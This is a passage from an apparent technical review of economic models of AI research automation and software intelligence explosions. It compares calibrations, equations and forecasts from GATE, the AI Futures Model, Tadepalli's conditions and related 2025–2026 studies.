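A rough calculation, using values from other studies rather than the paper's own calibration, shows why 5 per cent could matter. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, hardware efficiency and output, and all research depends on labour alone. The largest eigenvalue is then the sum of each sector's r multiplied by the share of its research that AI has automated. Automating 5 per cent of research adds 0.26 in hardware, where r is 5.2, and 0.015 in the wider economy, where r is about 0.3. Software then needs an r of about 0.73 instead of 1, so even the chess estimate of 0.83 would be high enough.

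Experimental compute makes the condition harder to meet, but less so than when the stock of chips is fixed. With two thirds of the weight on compute, Ho and Whitfill's figures gave 0.32 for software alone. If cheaper chips also increase the supply of compute for experiments, automating 5 per cent of hardware research raises the eigenvalue to 0.79, and automating 8 per cent raises it to 1. The required share is sensitive to hardware returns. It is 6 per cent if r for hardware is 7.1 and 10 per cent if r is 4.3, the two ends of the range that GATE gives for Davidson's estimate. If r fell to 1 as chips approached physical limits, the share would be 41 per cent.

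The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates but not how soon. The six-year result also depends on how quickly each sector responds, and hardware responds more slowly than software.

Bottlenecks can weaken the feedback loop as it runs. Suppose AI does 5 per cent of hardware research tasks and σ is 0.61. Once AI does a thousand times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, AI's tasks account for less than 0.1 per cent of any further growth in research effort, and the feedback almost disappears. The feedback can continue only if AI takes over more tasks. If AI automates half of all hardware research tasks, the ceiling on research effort rises about fivefold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. The speed of automation is therefore as important as the returns to research, but past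 growth data contain little evidence about it.

### Estimates from times of slow growth

GATE takes a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from Knoblach and colleagues, and uses it to represent how easily one task can replace another. This is partly reasonable, since chips that replace workers are a form of capital. But GATE also combines labour with ordinary capital in a Cobb–Douglas function, which sets the elasticity between them to 1, outside that range.

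A larger problem is that the model extrapolates far beyond the roughly twofold variation in the data on capital and labour. The table shows how output from two equally important inputs changes at different elasticities when only one input grows.

| σ | Output when one input doubles | Output when one input grows a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.9 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 24 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1,000 |

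The three values are almost impossible to tell apart within the range of past experience, but they lead to completely different economies in a simulation of full automation. The upper limit of 0.83 is also an assumption rather than a measurement. GATE imposes it so that tasks always remain complements, which rules out the possibility that abundant AI labour could fully make up for scarce human labour before the last task is automated.

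The elasticity may also change as AI improves. In a second review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls a constant ρ a significant limitation and suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions would not hold if ρ changed. Golub gives the example of AI systems that at first do routine work and make experienced employees more valuable, but later replace or supervise them. The elasticity could also differ between fields. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the field's bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI research, 2.58 and −0.10, lie on either side of GATE's range.

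Economy-wide estimates of research productivity, such as Bloom and colleagues' r of about 0.3, also come from periods of slow growth. Productivity growth depends on both research and how quickly firms adopt new technology, so a low r could partly reflect slow adoption.

Errors in the economy's r matter less than errors in σ, at least early on. With 5 per cent of other research automated, raising r from 0.3 to 1 would add only 0.035 to the eigenvalue in the rough calculation. With all of it automated, the same change would add 0.7, which is enough to determine whether growth accelerates.

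## The AI Futures Model and the choice of equations

Modellers choose their equations before they fit any numbers, and the choice can matter more than the numbers. The AI Futures Project published one forecasting model with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and replaced it in December with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

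### Three stages

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. To predict when this will happen, the model uses METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. The model extrapolates the time horizon as a function of effective compute until it reaches a length that the forecasters consider sufficient for an automated coder. Before then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve.

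The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human staff unnecessary. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence and approach the limits of what is possible.

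The same equations apply throughout. Coding labour L and experimental compute E produce a flow of experiments X, through a constant-elasticity function with diminishing returns to each input. Taste, written Q here, multiplies the result to give research effort:

R = Q · X

Research effort then improves software according to the Jones equation, with λ set to 1.

| Quantity | Median in December 2025 | Basis |
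|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| Change in the doubling time as horizons lengthen | Gets shorter | Judged |
| 80% horizon needed for an automated coder | 3 years of work (Kokotajlo), over a century (Lifland) | Judged |
| Substitution between coding labour and experimental compute (σ) | about 0.87 | Judged from estimates of how research would change with more compute or unlimited coders |
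| Taste of a top researcher relative to a median one | 3.7 | Judged |
| Speed at which AI's taste improves | – | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

Only the first and last rows use historical data, and the data in the last row are about skills other than research. According to the AI Futures Project, the speed at which taste improves also explains most of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's takeoff forecasts.

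### Taste outside the bottleneck

When σ is 0.87, a fixed stock of chips caps X, which makes a software intelligence explosion very unlikely in Whitfill and Wu's model. But with Lifland's parameters, 38 per cent of simulations meet the AI Futures Model's condition for such an explosion, because Q is outside the constant-elasticity function and the chip stock does not cap it.

Research effort depends heavily on where improvements in AI researchers enter the equation. Suppose AI researchers become 1,000 times better, and labour and compute have equal weights. Research effort rises 13-fold if the improvement counts as extra labour inside the function, but 1,000-fold if it counts as taste. Both treatments make extreme assumptions. The first assumes that making researchers better is like adding more of them, who all need the same chips. The second assumes that a better researcher learns proportionally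 more from every experiment, however good the experiments already are.

Let m be the number of times that taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Once coding labour no longer matters and the chips are fixed, R rises as A^m, so

g_A = A^(m−β)

If m exceeds β, progress accelerates through better taste alone, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. Lifland's medians are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. The same β implies an r of about 3.2, which in the simple model would mean a rapid explosion. In the AI Futures Model, progress slows because doubling A raises research effort by only 19 per cent instead of doubling it.

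The AI 2027 model had no separate term for taste. It used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, which made each doubling take 64 to 78 per cent as long as the last.

### Two treatments of fixed compute

Most of the debate about fixed compute concerns the value of σ. One forum post objects that a constant-elasticity function is static. It describes how much research today's inputs produce, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries change tomorrow's inputs. The post proposes a Jones-style equation in which compute and labour multiply each other and better algorithms make both more productive. With a fixed stock of chips, this amounts to

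g_A = (A^γ)^κ · (A^δ)^λ / A^β = A^(γκ + δλ − β)

The exponents κ and λ measure how strongly progress responds to compute and labour. The parameter γ measures how much algorithmic improvements increase what a chip can do in experiments, and δ measures how much they increase the output of AI researchers. Progress accelerates if γκ + δλ exceeds β.

Ho and Whitfill's calculation is a special case in which κ is 2/3, λ is 1/3, β is about 1.04, γ is 0 and δ is 1, so the sum is only 0.33. But δ could be larger than 1, since better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If δ were above about 3.1, the conclusion would reverse. According to the post, δ is probably the most important unknown, nobody can measure it yet, and history offers no comparable case.

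The two treatments are compatible, because a constant-elasticity function can supply the research effort in a Jones-style equation. But the value of σ determines whether δ matters in the long run. If σ is below 1 and AI labour becomes abundant, effort eventually grows only as fast as the productivity of the chips, A^γ. Progress then accelerates indefinitely only if γ exceeds β, however large δ is (taking the exponent on total effort as 1). The AI Futures Model has the same condition, with m in place of γ. A modeller who uses the multiplying form therefore needs evidence about the quality of AI researchers, whereas one who sets σ below 1 needs evidence about how much those researchers can learn from each unit of compute.

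### Why coding automation moved later

The group compared the dates its two models gave for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. With median parameters, the AI 2027 model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The table breaks down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031.

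| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone | about 2 years | Equations |
| Experimental compute added as an input | about 1 year | Equations |
| Slower assumed growth in compute and staff | about 1 year | Inputs |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year | Inputs |

Changed equations therefore account for about three of the five years. The first row partly reflects diminishing returns, which the old model accidentally omitted. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. With β at 0.315 and effort growing steadily, permanently doubling effort eventually makes A about nine times higher than it would have been, but the growth rate returns to its old value.

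The remaining difference in the first row comes from how the old model estimated AI's contribution between the present and the milestone. About half of it was due to a bug. The other half came from a choice between two ways of interpolating, and no data existed to decide between them.

### Curves that agree on the past

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym had criticised the AI 2027 model at length in June 2025, mainly for its faster-than-exponential curve. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for superhuman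 coders.

A hypothetical example shows why past data do not rule out such a curve. In the first column, the horizon doubles every 6 months. In the second, the first doubling takes 7.3 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Month | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 24 | 64 minutes | 54 minutes |
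| 30 (latest data) | 2.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 42 | 8.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 54 | 34 hours | 440 hours |
| 66 | 137 hours | 270,000 hours |

Up to month 30, the curves never differ by more than about 20 per cent, and measurement error can easily hide a gap of that size. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide would include both values for month 42.

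The choice of curve also determines how much the other parameters matter. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the exponential reaches it in month 89 and the other curve in month 58. Raising the requirement to 125 years delays the exponential by three and a half years but the other curve by only eight months. A disagreement as wide as Kokotajlo and Lifland's over the required horizon therefore matters much more under the exponential than under the other curve.

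The critic fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The critic also ran the AI 2027 model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent. The critic argued that, with so few data points, each additional parameter made the model less trustworthy.

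Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted several points, including that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. A revised version treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain and pushed the median date for superhuman coders back by about two years. But the group kept the faster-than-exponential curve as its main assumption, on the theoretical grounds that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. This supports using some curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or that each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the last. The group had also acknowledged that the horizon might never become infinite, because METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate, and even people fail more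 often on longer tasks.

When the new model appeared, the critic said that it still needed to be tested against data and that METR's exponential had held up better than the AI 2027 curve. Switching the new model to an exponential moves Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, but a doubling time of four months would move it back to 2030.

Doubling times have been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Either the faster-than-exponential curve or a one-time boost would explain this. Kokotajlo leaned towards a one-time boost in December, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks and companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024.

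### Forecasts and revisions

With Lifland's parameters, the December model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. Lifland personally forecast mid-2032, to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 43 per cent chance that it would follow within three. Lifland raised these chances to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

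The forecasts then moved earlier three times. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes came from new parameter values. Both forecasters shortened the current doubling time, to 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo reduced the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

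The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the medians only slightly but the equations more. It added company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, as alternatives to the time horizon. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the first half of 2028.

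All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is limited evidence, because the same people chose the threshold for each method, and they concede they may have been biased towards their existing views. The revised model also simulated the training run that each software improvement requires, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Under the three-month-old model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They put the chance that AI will match or beat top experts at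 virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

One of their methods keeps the old model and discards every simulation that does not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Filtering can correct the parameters but not the equations, and it relies on a small part of the original distribution. Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and wrong equations as explanations for the failed forecast but could not reach a firm conclusion. A simpler calculation, which extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, gives July or September 2027.

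Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different part of the model's structure, which treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on collecting data in other fields. The model assumes the link between the two milestones, so faster research at Anthropic is no evidence against their view.

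### Measuring research taste

Until October 2026, forecasters set the taste parameters by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly measured one part of taste, an AI system's ability to design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. They gave 20 models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a small language model. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate AI coder, the same in every run, carried it out on a single GPU. The budget was 40 GPU-hours.

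Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model that needs half as much chip time as the baseline to reach the same score has a compute multiplier of 2. The compute multiplier is close to what Q stands for in the equations. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

To connect this to forecasts, they compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability that has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Kokotajlo's August parameters imply that taste doubles about every 8 points, but in the benchmark it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the measured rate in the AI Futures Model raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and moves the median date of superintelligence from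 mid-2030 to late 2028.

The size of the effect follows from the condition m > β. A share of 51 per cent means m and β are about equal in the median simulation. The measured rate makes m about 1.7 times larger, so each doubling of taste takes roughly 25 per cent less time than the one before.

The measurement has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. The measurement also depends on fitting two straight lines with a break at the release of GPT-5.2. Before the break, taste doubled only every 15.7 points. At that rate, m would be about half of β, and each doubling would take almost twice as long as the last. The two lines fit much better than one, but the line after the break covers less than a year.

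The result also depends on the output measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores, regardless of how much compute an AI model had used, they found steady doubling every 14.6 months and no significant break. The compute multiplier fits the AI Futures Model's equations better, but it doesn't measure how far an AI model exceeds the experts' best result.

Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that the recent rate will continue, that it also applies to frontier research on far more chips, and that the ability to choose worthwhile problems improves equally fast. All their tasks could be scored quickly and reliably. When they withheld the scoring method in four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found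 none with a component new to the literature. If further progress needs new ideas, the recent rate may not last.

They also applied the measured rate to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which has a different structure. For progress to be self-sustaining in that model, research effort must rise by at least 0.154 log points for each point on the index, but reported productivity gains suggest a rise of only about 0.09. With better taste included, progress is self-sustaining across most of the plausible range if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this holds only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

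## Tadepalli's two conditions

Most calibrations of the software feedback loop start from the point where AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead asks whether AI is taking over research quickly enough for progress to accelerate while people still do part of the work. Researchers can estimate this from growth rates they already observe.

In the Jones equation, research effort is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, many copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. To avoid this, the model divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do, however many copies are running.

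### Capability and efficiency

AI progress helps research by raising capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks). Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency. The model holds the human staff and the stock of chips fixed.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, the value in GATE. The table uses the model's formula to calculate research output in a few cases, as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone. AI labour is the work the chips could do, also as a multiple of the human staff.

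| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 | AI labour 100 | AI labour 1,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

Efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks that only people can do limit output, as in Davidson's 2023 model. The last column shows this limit, which only further automation raises.

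Greater capability alone isn't enough, because the supply of AI labour stays the same. With AI labour at 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to output, since the same chips have to cover more tasks. Output can't exceed the combined labour of people and machines, which is 11. If ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size can't sustain exponential growth.

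Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent. With λ and β as in the Jones equation, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

λη > β

λμ / (1−σ) > β

Dividing by 1−σ converts the fall in the human-only share into a rise in the ceiling. The human-only share never reaches zero in the model, but acceleration doesn't require it to, as long as it shrinks fast enough. If AI took over the last task, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would matter.

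### The two ratios

The level of AI technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. As with r, though, a period of steady growth gives the ratios that matter. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates, with half the weight on the estimate from *The Price of Progress*. The 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories, equivalent to about 2.4-fold a year. The result is barely above the threshold of 1, so in the model a cut of about 6 per cent in the efficiency return would prevent an explosion.

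Calculating the capability return requires knowing how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks, but nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses task length, the time a human expert needs for a task, as a substitute, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

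Converting a longer horizon into a larger share of automatable work requires an assumption about how working hours are spread over task lengths. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, so the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, doubling the horizon from any starting point makes 60 per cent of the remaining human work automatable and leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40 per cent.

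On its current set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Only 46 per cent of this counts, because the rest came from growth in training compute, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The capability return is therefore

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.47

or 3.45 before the inputs are rounded. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Slower horizon growth would not change the conclusion. With the 165-day doubling time from METR's older tasks, the return would be about 2.8. With the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave for the period since 2019, it would be about 2.1.

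### How good is the substitute?

The Pareto tail is the weakest part of this calculation. The estimate of k comes from METR's test tasks, and only 96 of those in the sample have measured human times. The fitted tail begins at four hours, and 15 of these 96 tasks take longer than that, with the longest taking 18.5 hours. A true Pareto tail would give about the same k wherever the fit began, but starting at two hours gives 0.73 and starting at one hour gives 0.52.

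Missing data may also make the tail look too thin. METR's suite has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. If research contains more long projects than the sample suggests, k is too high and AI is taking over research more slowly than the calculation implies.

Other data give similar or higher values of k. Issues from open-source software projects give 1.87, but the developers had been asked to choose issues that would take at most two hours. A set of tasks from 44 occupations gives 1.34, though this comes from summary figures that aren't directly comparable. The capability condition still holds if k is 0.52 or if σ is zero, since either change alone gives a return of about 1.4. Both changes together would reduce the return to 0.5.

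In this mapping, an AI with an infinite horizon could do every research task. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that an infinite horizon would show only that the AI is perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. Such an AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

### The simulation

Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws of the six inputs. Growth rates in the table are in log points per year.

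| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of variance removed by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Tail of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

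The efficiency return exceeds 1 in 56 per cent of draws and the capability return in 85 per cent. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The median capability return is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up.

The last column of the table measures how much easier it would be to predict whether a draw meets both conditions if one input were known. Overall, 49 per cent of draws meet both, so a forecaster who knows none of the inputs can do little better than toss a coin. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none meets both conditions, while among the fifth with the fastest, 85 per cent do. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 49 per cent,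 0.13 at 85 per cent and zero when the outcome is certain. Averaged over all possible rates of efficiency growth, knowing the rate reduces the variance by 45 per cent.

Learning the values of all five other inputs at once would remove only 24 per cent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 per cent comes from combinations of inputs. For example, the growth of research effort matters most when efficiency growth is close to the threshold. These percentages also depend on the range given to each input. Horizon growth scores zero partly because its range is narrow, and the percentages don't account for inputs that the model leaves out.

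The 49 per cent figure is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Even if the model were exactly right, the data are noisy and come from an earlier period of AI development, so they could not support a precise probability.

A more robust result is that the return to efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws. Research effort is the denominator of both ratios, so an error in measuring it can't change which one is lower.

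### Testing the assumptions

The model uses all its compute to run AI researchers and none for experiments, though Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute gives a rough test. With total effort growing by 1.15 and both returns divided by three, the efficiency return becomes 0.92 / 1.15 / 3, or about 0.27, and the capability return becomes about 0.86, so neither condition holds. The comfortable margin on the capability condition therefore depends on leaving out experiments.

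Leaving out superhuman research taste has the opposite effect. The model treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by taste.

The method also assumes a single period of balanced growth, but the growth rates come from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates go back to about 2012 and the fourth begins in 2024. Which staff are counted matters even more. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points. Using that growth rate would raise the efficiency return to 4.4, but the rate falls outside the simulation's range for research effort.

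The average of 0.92 combines four estimates that disagree about which gains would continue on a fixed stock of chips. One of them, 0.09, covers only gains that don't depend on scale. If those were the only gains left, the efficiency return would be about 0.1. That estimate pulls down the average, but the simulation almost never draws a rate near it. Drawing from the four estimates separately, in proportion to their weights, would still put the efficiency return above 1 in roughly 57 per cent of draws. The result therefore depends mainly on how much weight the low estimate deserves.

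### How long a record is needed

Both conditions concern the long run. If only the capability condition holds, progress can still speed up for a while as AI takes over more tasks, until efficiency limits it. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum length of record needed to tell lasting acceleration from steady growth under nearly ideal conditions.

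In their model, ideas arrive at random and each one multiplies AI capability by the same factor. The average wait between ideas stays the same under steady growth, while under acceleration each idea shortens the average wait for the next. The observer sees every idea and knows the initial rate and how much each idea would raise it. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01), an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction.

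| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% gain | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold gain | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Many small ideas reveal a trend sooner because the random waits average out. By the time of the decision, the pace has risen about 1.7-fold with 1 per cent gains but 11-fold with doublings, which leaves little time to respond.

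Li and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Real observers would need longer because they see model releases and test scores rather than individual ideas, and because they don't know the underlying rate. Not knowing the rate would probably raise the number of ideas needed by a factor of about 1.6, although Li and colleagues have not proved this.

Weak acceleration is even harder to detect. Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07, with λ at 0.6, implies that the growth rate responds to capability only a tenth as strongly as in the table. By the same formula, the observer would need about 600 ideas of 1 per cent each, which would take almost three years.

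Faster methods exist, but they raise more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and looks for a break in the trend. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

Applied to real scores, the method finds that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase at 90 per cent and notes a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Like the shorter doubling times, the scores alone don't distinguish a one-time boost from the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

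The same record can even suggest a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which counts against a slowdown.

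A longer record would help only if researchers knew the right equation. Ord shows that whether growth diverges depends on how progress responds at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. If the growth rate of A rises in proportion to log A, growth is faster than exponential but never diverges. A growth rate proportional to A^0.125 stays within about 1 per cent of that logarithmic rate as A goes from 1,000 to 10,000, yet it leads to divergence in finite time. Tadepalli's conditions avoid this ambiguity by assuming that η and μ stay constant forever.

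Ord proposes measuring how long each round of improvement takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. If that time can't fall below some minimum, growth can become very fast but can't diverge. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report these times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

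## Data from partly automated laboratories

The calibrations so far use growth rates from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, this was no longer true at the leading companies. The table lists some of these companies' own measurements, which Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. report.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
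| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often AI makes better research decisions than people | From 50% for the models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding agents | 100-fold growth in the six months to July 2026 |

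These figures measure activity, but the Jones equation takes research effort as its input. If 26 per cent is treated as the share of research tasks that AI has automated, Davidson's formula, with σ at 0.61, implies that automating them multiplies the output of research labour by between 1.35 and 2.2. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

Counting code is even less informative. One example, from a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, involves engineers who used to spend half their time coding. If every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can at most double their code output. An eightfold rise means either the proportions are not fixed or much of the extra code adds little.

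### One measure of effort for people and machines

Cunningham and colleagues tried to connect this kind of evidence to the older data. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

return to research × response of effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

Only the middle term requires data on AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take r, the return to research, from the period of human research. They can do so because they treat all research effort as a single quantity, R, so a unit of R has the same effect on algorithms whether humans or AI systems supply it. This assumption would fail if AI systems were good at tuning existing methods but poor at inventing new ones, and the value of r from human research would then be wrong for a laboratory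 full of AI agents.

To measure capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each log point of training compute goes with about 6.5 more points on the index. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does, although scale-dependent progress makes this doubtful. With efficiency and effort both tripling every year, r is 1. The condition becomes

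1 × (response of effort to capabilities) × 6.5 > 1

so each additional point must raise research effort by at least 0.154 log points, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That gives a productivity gain of ln(4)/16, or 0.087 log points (about 9 per cent), per index point.

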